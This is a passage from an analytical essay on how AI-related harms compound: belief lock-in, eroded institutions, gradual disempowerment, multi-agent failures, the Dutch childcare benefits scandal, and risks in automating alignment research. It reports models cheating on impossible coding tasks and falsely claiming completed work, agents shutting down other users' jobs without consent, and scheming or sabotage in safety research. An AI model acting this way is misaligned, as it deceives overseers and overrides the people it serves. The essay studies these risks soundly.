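The group's estimate converges on the truth below this threshold, but Qiu and colleagues prove that above it the group becomes confident in a false value with probability 1. With 100 people and one AI system, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. They add that huge groups don't automatically meet the condition, because people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

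The weight of old evidence grows the way errors do in the simple model of growth and repair. If the product is 1.1, evidence from the first trip is counted about 13,800 times after 100 more trips. It keeps about 9 per cent of the total weight however many measurements follow, so its random errors never average out. A small change can push a group over the critical value. In a group of 100 people with λ₁ at 0.1, an update that made the system slightly more persuasive, raising λ₂ from 0.095 to 0.105, would move the product from 0.95 to 1.05.

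Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred agents, all run on GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" run on the same model summarised everyone's opinions, and the agents revised their own after consulting it. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, although the average on one question had started close to 0.5. Averaging alone would not move a balanced group to 0.9, so the language model's own tendencies probably contributed. The simulation shows that such convergence is possible, but it doesn't show that people would behave this way, because the agents received no new evidence and were instructed how much to trust the authority.

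The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

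This evidence is suggestive but not strong. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for other factors, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They don't know why diversity dropped, and acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. Lower diversity is also a much weaker finding than lock-in, because people can converge on a true belief or start using a chatbot for fewer purposes.

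### An ordinary decision near the barrier

Lock-in makes the stake bound ρ depend on how close the world is to a barrier. Suppose clinics use one of two record formats, A or B, and an AI system chooses the format for one clinic in five. The other clinics choose for themselves and are equally likely to pick either format. The barrier is a gap of 20 clinics. If a format falls that far behind, its supplier closes and nobody can choose it again. The formats work equally well today, but a future with B is worth 1,000 units more than a future with A.

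An aligned system would choose B every time, so if all later decisions are aligned, each new clinic has a 60 per cent chance of picking B. A's chance of winning is then about 1.5^(lead − 20). The stake of the system's next decision is 1,000 times the difference that choosing A instead of B makes to this chance.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Stake of the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 per cent | 0.25 units |
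| 10 | 1.7 per cent | 14 units |
| 15 | 13 per cent | 110 units |
| 19 | 67 per cent | 556 units |

The decision is the same in every row, and the clinic involved notices no difference. Developers who estimated ρ at launch would have put it at a quarter of a unit. If the system chose for every clinic, the decision at a lead of 19 would account for all 1,000 units and the earlier decisions for none, as with the errors at the power station.

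The rise in the stake comes from the assumption that an aligned system takes over. If all later choices were random, as in Arthur's model, each decision would have a stake of 50 units at any lead between the barriers. Early choices therefore have low stakes only if somebody will correct them in time. If a system chose for a fifth of the clinics and always picked A, that format would typically lock in after about 100 clinics, when the system had made only 20 of the choices. With a latency of 20 decisions or more, the first retraining would usually come too late.

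## Damage to institutions and shared resources

In most areas of life, people rely on institutions to correct errors in time. Courts overturn wrong decisions, agencies inspect factories, newspapers expose officials who ignore complaints, and professionals review each other's work. An error that damages one of these institutions makes later errors more harmful, including unrelated ones.

Suppose a tax office makes 1,000 mistakes a year, and each mistake causes 1 unit of harm per month until an appeals office corrects it. If the appeals office corrects half of the outstanding mistakes every month, a mistake lasts two months on average, and a year's mistakes cause 2,000 units of harm. In general, N mistakes cause N/c units of harm, where c is the share corrected each month.

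| Share corrected each month | Average life of a mistake | Harm from a year's mistakes | Extra harm if the share falls by one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 2,000 | 41 |
| 20% | 5 months | 5,000 | 263 |
| 10% | 10 months | 10,000 | 1,111 |
| 5% | 20 months | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The tax office makes the same number of mistakes in every row. Losing one percentage point causes 41 units of harm when the appeals office is healthy and 5,000 when it is already failing, so the harm from repeated damage to the appeals office is superadditive.

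An AI system can cause this damage without making any mistakes of its own. Suppose the appeals office can decide 100 appeals a month, and AI assistants make it easy to write a good one. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, an appeal takes 1/(100 − n) months on average if n new appeals arrive each month. That is three days at 90 appeals a month, 15 days at 98 and a month at 99. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit. The office's time is a shared resource, and each additional appeal slows all the others. An overseer who scores the appeals on their quality would rate them all as good and miss the delay.

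Christiano's valuation counts the part of this harm that comes from mistakes other people and systems will make after the appeals office has weakened. As with the disabled backup, it leaves out the AI system's own later mistakes.

Predictable law is a shared resource too. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that large-scale cooperation depends on rules that apply equally to everyone. In a place where bribery is normal, an AI system trained to satisfy local users would learn to help them with informal payments and favours. Each bribe may save one user a long wait, but widespread bribery makes the rules less reliable for everyone. Kazeev and Phan base their argument on research into institutions and prosperity, and do not measure any effect of AI.

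### Collapse after many small disruptions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause such a catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for example when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it would once have survived.

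Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe officials, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

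The cyberattack is the weak point of this scenario. Kasirzadeh's general argument is that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The scenario makes a good case that earlier damage to institutions would make a disaster much worse, but it is less convincing as an example of small harms that are enough to bring down a society by themselves.

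Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is true, but connections also let societies help each other, and most recovered from the pandemic.

Whether disruptions add up to a collapse depends on how much a society recovers between them. Suppose a society collapses after losing 100 units of resilience, and each disruption removes 5. If it regains 10 per cent of its accumulated loss before each new disruption, the loss levels off at 50 units and the society survives indefinitely. If it regains only 4 per cent, it collapses at the 40th disruption. After five disruptions, the accumulated loss is about 20 units with 10 per cent recovery and 23 with 4 per cent, so it would be hard to tell early on whether the society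 was heading for collapse.

Resilience is a serious answer to the accumulative hypothesis because spare hospital beds, backup power and independent courts help with many kinds of failure, so nobody has to predict which AI system will cause the next one. A society with enough of these safeguards can absorb disruptions indefinitely. But much of its ability to recover comes from institutions that the disruptions may damage. If the recovery rate fell from 10 to 4 per cent, a safe society would become one that eventually collapses.

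### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how institutions could keep functioning but stop serving people. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control over the state and the economy, and people also have influence because both systems need their labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers and clerks has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. These reasons weaken if AI does the work and generates the tax revenue. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' support.

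The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or because their rivals are using it. Society as a whole can drift away from human interests even if each system follows its immediate instructions. Every overseer might then score each task correctly, and the sum of those scores would still leave out the harm.

This could happen to a check on government. Suppose an unlawful order requires the cooperation of 100 officials, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. A ministry then replaces the officials, one at a time, with software that always obeys.

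| Human officials left | Chance that somebody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 0 | 0% |

Replacing the first official lowers the chance of a refusal by only 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the last lowers it by 2. A manager who judged each replacement by its effect on costs and speed could count all 100 as successes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can just move the problem. If AI takes most jobs, a government could replace people's wages by taxing AI companies and supporting everybody from the proceeds. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would depend much less on them.

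*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that this is unlikely to disempower everyone if AI systems are aligned. Even without wages, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and they would have truthful AI assistants to warn them if they were about to lose control. A group that small should be able to coordinate. Because the process is gradual, people would also understand it better as it unfolded and could respond then, with AI's help. The critique estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

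These are good reasons to doubt that all humans will be disempowered, but they are weaker reasons to think institutions are safe. The critique accepts that most people could lose their influence while a few owners and officials keep theirs. Courts and elections would then have failed at their purpose, even if the remaining rulers were well informed.

A warning also has to reach someone who wants to hear it and can act on it. The critique itself describes a world in which people come to prefer assistants that play down the danger, and companies compete to supply them. It is also unclear whose interests a government's assistants would serve. One loyal to a ministry might give it excellent advice on how to depend less on voters.

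Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also resist, as when the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, demanding protection from AI. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a uniform global decline is improbable.

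This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes people will stay passive, but it goes slightly too far. Kasirzadeh's account allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks between institutions before explaining why they might fail. Resistance is not always reassuring either. Jedlička notes that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, and expects that opposition to AI could lead to serious social conflict. Resistance also has to begin while protest still works, and people can't resist a harm they haven't noticed.

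### Why accumulating harm is hard to see

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use. In its example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and would pass a safety check, but over many conversations the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider any other explanation.

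Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook such harm. One is salience. A dangerous answer can be copied and shown to others, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no such record. Another is attribution. Someone who becomes lonelier while using a chatbot may be lonely because of it, or may be using it because they are lonely. When an institution gets worse, its AI-assisted decisions are only one of many possible causes.

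The third reason is that these effects are hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period of study, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group. The effect may also be too small to detect in a short study. Suppose an AI system lowers people's trust in the courts by 0.02 standard deviations a month. A one-month trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If the monthly effects simply added up, trust would fall by a full standard deviation over 50 months. A trial of that length would need only 16 people in each group for the same chance of detection, but the harm would already have happened.

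However, the evidence for large effects is thin, and the difficulty of measuring a harm is not evidence that it exists. Li and colleagues say that social media research identifies mechanisms to investigate but does not prove that AI has the same effects. They cite a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may already have differed from the others. Another study found that three weeks of interaction with a flattering AI system affected how people sought advice and their satisfaction with real-world social contact. Neither study examined effects on courts, agencies or the press.

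### Groups that do worse than their members

Experiments with groups of AI agents give clearer evidence that individual behaviour can be a poor guide to collective results. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested resources and could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers showed all nine agents the same number in some groups and gave each agent a different number in others. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers distributed them among the groups.

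Agents running the model Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to resource A when group members saw the same number, and 158 when they saw different numbers. An audit of individual choices would have found almost no difference. But groups that shared a number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Agents who saw the same number presumably tended to make the same choice, so too many or too few of them chose A. Gemini showed a similar pattern, but Haiku chose A every time, whatever number it saw.

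*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, with one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

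When Claude Mythos Preview worked as a team, the share of sepsis cases its programs caught was 59 percentage points lower. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28, and according to the task description, a missed case was fatal. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers kept to the parts they had been given, which is usually sensible. As a result, the Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program less often, found fewer of its failures and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

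This is good evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not assign the three behaviours at random. The AI model that labelled them also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap on that task for just one model. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus a safety lead with authority to change any part of the program.

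The agents in that study had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that worked for different users but drew on the same resource. It compared a team that had one agent per user with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table gives the results for teams whose agents could message each other.

| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
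|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, and the coordinator honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

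The causes varied. In the competition for computing time, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's special request, but it had seen the message before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still did not move a routine appointment to make room.

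Opus 5 agents never shut down another user's computing job without consent, while the GPT agents did so several times per run. But runs with this kind of interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. An overseer who scored only how agents treated each other would have favoured the less productive runs.

These losses are avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, Opus 5's teams succeeded 95 per cent of the time, more often than the coordinator did. The comparison also somewhat favours the coordinator, because it received all the users' requests in one place. Each run began afresh, so a team that wasted its computing budget did not leave a smaller one for the next team. The experiments show that reasonable individual conduct can produce a poor collective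 result, but they do not test whether the harm then compounds.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It stopped their payments and demanded all the money back, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The case documents how single decisions led to institutional damage. It is only partly about AI, because people were responsible for the harsh policy, although a later parliamentary inquiry also examined the use of discriminatory risk profiles.

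One decision could lead to much larger losses for a family. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. They fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the outlet's other report from the same month puts the figure at more than 1,600.

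The institutions that should have corrected the tax office also failed, and the hunt for fraud continued for years, largely unnoticed. An effective appeals system would have stopped many of these losses early. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (2023) analyses the shortcomings of parliamentary and judicial control. The inquiry's 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), examined parliament's role as well as the government's. It concluded that the cabinet and parliament failed the public, agencies acted unlawfully, and the judiciary offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

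The damage then spread to the institutions themselves. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* records that an earlier inquiry had found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law, and that the government resigned in response. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired the later inquiry, said when he presented its report that some victims' trust in the branches of the state could not be restored.

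Lost trust also made the errors harder to repair. When the compensation scheme began, officials widely assumed that the records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had never received a letter. The newspaper NRC has since reported that about 20,000 parents received compensation to which they were not entitled (NL Times, 2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not determine the number without reassessing every file. The government had good reason to give parents the benefit of the doubt after years of wrongly disbelieving them, but without records that everyone trusted, doing so meant compensating more people who were not entitled to it.

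The case also supports those who expect institutions to adapt. By June 2025, the judiciary and child-protection bodies had reviewed their own conduct and begun to make improvements, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025). These improvements may protect future families, but they came too late to prevent the losses of families whose benefits had stopped more than a decade before.

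### Harm counted one incident at a time

Accumulated harm can go unreported when a law applies its reporting threshold to each incident separately. Suppose companies must report any incident that causes more than €1 million of damage, and a company's automated benefits system wrongly demands €30,000 from each of 20,000 families, or €600 million in total. The company has nothing to report if each demand counts as a separate incident, because each is only 3 per cent of the threshold. But if the faulty rule behind all the demands counts as the incident, the damage is 600 times the threshold.

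The definition of an incident therefore matters more in this case than the size of the threshold. Counted separately, each demand would fall below a threshold as low as €100,000. A threshold measured in money or deaths would also leave out a child's years in care or a family's loss of trust in the courts.

Lawmakers still have good reasons to count incidents separately. An incident has a date, a place and usually somebody responsible, so a regulator can verify it and a company knows in advance what it must report. A slow decline in the quality of public decisions has none of these, and holding one company liable for it could be unfair.

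Grouping harms by their common cause would solve the problem with the benefits system, but not the one with the overloaded appeals office. If the office already receives 90 appeals a month and ten companies' assistants each add two, the total rises to 110 and the backlog starts to grow. No single company caused this, since any one of them alone would have raised the average wait only from 3 days to less than 4.

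Kasirzadeh describes a related gap in AI regulation. Some regulators give each firm or activity a risk score based on its likely harm and use the scores to direct inspections. Separate frameworks deal with social harms and with catastrophes, so harms that build up across these categories may go unnoticed. The Dutch parliament eventually examined the benefits scandal as a whole, but it set up its first inquiry into childcare benefit only in July 2020, sixteen years after the wrongful demands began.

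## Research that goes in the wrong direction

People often depend on researchers to notice errors so that institutions can correct them, but research can also make errors larger. Suppose a group designs an honesty test for AI systems that accidentally gives hesitant answers higher scores. The test does no harm by itself. Other groups then use it to compare training methods, later papers build on the winning method, and a company relies on those papers when it releases a system that sounds modest but deceives its users.

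The test's flaw affects every study that uses it, and the release may do harm that no correction can undo. A reviewer who checked the later papers one at a time would see only careful experiments that use a standard test.

### Tasks that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that something similar could happen when AI agents take over alignment research. Under the plan it examines, each generation of agents helps people study the next. The agents and people together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

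This plan could fail through deliberate sabotage, which the debate-based safety case is meant to limit by counting bad actions. Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside. Their agents can give bad research advice without a hidden aim, by making mistakes that neither they nor human reviewers notice.

These mistakes are most likely in what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks the clear success criteria of a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but people may still judge it well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone can define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed.

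A safety assessment involves at least two such tasks. The first is interpreting the measurements. Developers can't test a powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much these reveal about the system in use. A mistake here is an output-level failure, because an individual piece of research reaches a wrong conclusion.

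The second task is combining the evidence. An aggregation-level failure occurs when every piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the overall conclusion is wrong because nobody accounted for how the pieces depend on each other.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose a company starts with even odds that a new system is safe. Ten papers then report favourable results, each of which would double those odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is dangerous is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and nine provide no evidence beyond the first, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is about 33 per cent.

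In a similar example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Each paper may describe its own result and uncertainty correctly, but multiplying the results together is an error because they depend on the same theory. If the company releases systems once the odds reach 100 to 1, the seventh paper appears to justify the release by raising the odds from 64 to 128.

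Even a small chance that the shared assumption is false can matter a great deal. Suppose each test gives a favourable result 80 per cent of the time for a safe system and 40 per cent of the time for a dangerous one. If the assumption is false, every test gives a favourable result whatever the system is like. Let d be the chance that the assumption is false. After n favourable papers, the odds of safety are

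((1 − d) × 0.8ⁿ + d) / ((1 − d) × 0.4ⁿ + d)

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Odds of safety after ten favourable papers | Chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98 to 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 12 to 1 | 8% |
| 10% | 2 to 1 | 34% |

More papers of the same kind can weaken the evidence. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the tests don't work, the odds that the system is safe peak at about 19 to 1 after six favourable papers and fall to 2 to 1 after twenty. They fall because even a safe system should have failed about four of the twenty tests, so a perfect record suggests that the tests don't work.

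Readers who know that AI-written research is unreliable may give each paper less weight. This helps, but does not solve the problem if they still treat the papers as independent. A reader who starts at even odds and lets each paper raise them by only 20 per cent reaches about 6 to 1 after ten papers, which is fairly cautious. After a hundred papers, which AI agents can easily produce, the same reader reaches about 83 million to 1.

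Dependence between papers can also be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be correlated even if no two of them are. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record how each lands and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you predict another, but any two determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

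An agent could select a few important papers for people to combine, which would leave fewer connections to check. But people would then have to trust the agent to judge which papers were important.

### Why reviewers may miss AI errors

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI-generated errors may be harder to find. The most important is how developers train the agents. If people reward research that looks correct to them, training removes only the mistakes they notice. Further training on the same judgements may make the remaining errors more convincing.

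Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. This is easy to correct once a reviewer notices it. Later research may be much harder to check because it uses concepts or arguments that people can't follow. Reviewers will also have less time for each paper if agents produce many more of them.

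Current systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29 per cent of samples. These errors are often easy to catch. They show that agents can produce false results without a long-term plan, but they don't show that the errors will become undetectable.

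Using several AI reviewers can catch errors that a single reviewer would miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. An unstated assumption may be hard to notice for the same reason. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show how much correct work the reviewers would have rejected.

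As with the repeated debates in the safety case, a larger panel adds little if its members make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

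9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent ones.

### Communities that settle too early

Researchers can also settle on a wrong theory even when they all reason well and report their results honestly. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. An old treatment has a well-known success rate, and a new one is actually better. The researchers start with different beliefs about how likely the new treatment is to be better, and each uses the treatment they think is more promising.

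| Researcher | Belief at the start | Treatment used | Belief after both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

C and D both get results that count slightly against the new treatment, which happens by chance 16 per cent of the time. All four hear both results and update their beliefs correctly. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody uses it again. They learn nothing about it from further work with the old treatment, so the mistake becomes permanent. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.56 and continued testing it.

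Zollman's model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who in 1998 modelled an infinite line of people. If each person sees only the results of the two nearest neighbours, then under mild conditions on their initial beliefs, the whole line is certain to settle on the better action. If everybody also sees the results of a small group, the "royal family", the line can settle on the worse action, because an unlucky run in that group's results misleads everyone at once.

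Zollman simulated smaller groups and found a similar effect. Researchers in a ring, who each heard from two neighbours, were more likely to find the better treatment than researchers who all heard from each other, but they took much longer. In the ring, an unlucky result affected only a few researchers, so others kept testing the new treatment and could eventually correct the mistake.

This does not mean that scientists should generally share less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had compared a success rate of 50 per cent with one of 50.1 per cent. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better rate to 51 per cent, with ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below 2 percentage points. At 52.5 per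 cent it disappeared. With 100 researchers and the original rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was always right but took an average of 1,977.

The Zollman effect matters mainly when there are few researchers, little data and theories of nearly equal merit. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies, such as requiring more data before accepting a theory or having some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse. Both keep alternatives open without hiding evidence.

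Their reply is convincing about bad luck, but less so about a flaw that all the researchers share. In these models every experiment is noisy but unbiased, so enough data will reveal the better treatment. If all the researchers use a test that favours the worse treatment, more data will make them more confident in their mistake. A thousand copies of one AI agent may therefore provide much less protection against this kind of error than a thousand researchers with different methods.

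In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a research community that takes advice from one AI tool. Each of 100 teams made 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods, and the value of one choice depended on others. When a team consulted the tool, the tool recommended the most successful team's settings for ten of those choices, ignoring how they fitted with the other ten. Averaged over all conditions, this advice reduced the diversity of methods during the search by 25 per cent.

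The advice produced early gains both for teams that could explore five of the choices by themselves and for teams that could explore fifteen. By the end, the five-choice teams kept a small benefit, but the fifteen-choice teams' gains had often turned into losses. An overseer who judged the tool by its early results would have approved it in both cases. Advice tailored to each team's other choices worked better across a wider range of problems. The simulated tool always knew which single change would help a team most, though, and a real tool is unlikely to.

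### How research corrects itself

Science has made enormous progress despite bad judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Most of them accepted the idea without good evidence, then abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Later work often corrects errors in this way, especially in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but it does so less reliably in fields such as psychology.

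Correction can also be slow in fields with plenty of experiments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study that requested data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent. In another study, a researcher tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning methods from the text of the papers and succeeded with 63.5 per cent. A result that can't be reproduced is hard for other people to check, though it may still be correct, since the researchers may have left out details or declined to share their data. Journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand.

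*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a further difficulty in alignment research, which is a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A drug trial shows directly how a drug affects patients, but a patient may die. Researchers can avoid that risk by testing the drug in a petri dish, but the results may not show what it does in a person.

Developers who want to make AI more profitable can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. They could train a system to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. The later tests risk more money and more legal trouble, but an irresponsible company could survive several failures and learn from them. Griffin sees no similar progression for testing whether a superintelligent system is aligned. The direct test is to deploy the system, and if it is misaligned,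 there may be no chance to learn from the failure.

Developers can test their methods on weaker systems first. Griffin thinks much then depends on whether the lessons carry over to systems more capable than people. One reader replied that AI has improved quickly but continuously, with smaller gaps between releases. Small gaps help if failures appear gradually, but much less if a failure appears only in systems capable enough to hide it.

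Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. The essay divides research into three kinds, according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, a clear measurement shows whether the work has succeeded.
- In normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue.

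Carlsmith places much alignment research in the second group. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, and companies that want AI to do biology or physics have strong reasons to solve the same evaluation problems. Conceptual work worries Carlsmith more, because people often keep disagreeing about it. But once agents can do empirical research as well as the best human experts, they can run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check conceptual work. They can also study how AI systems behave on tasks that people can't evaluate directly.

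The ten-paper example supports part of this argument. If the shared assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, another ten favourable papers would lower the odds of safety from 2:1 to about 1.1:1. Research that reduced that chance to 1 per cent would raise the odds to 12:1. Agents that can test a shared assumption are therefore much more useful than agents that produce more papers based on it.

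Somebody still has to identify the assumption and judge whether the test is relevant to the new system. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because people have to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how difficult it will be to combine that evidence. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that agents at the level of top human experts won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that people could be confident in their assessment of even the next generation and still be wrong.

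They see two main ways to train agents for such judgements. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but they would need to predict whether it would. They could also divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of those would still be hard, and current methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

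### Letting benchmarks decide

A study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley avoids many of these judgements by using benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking.

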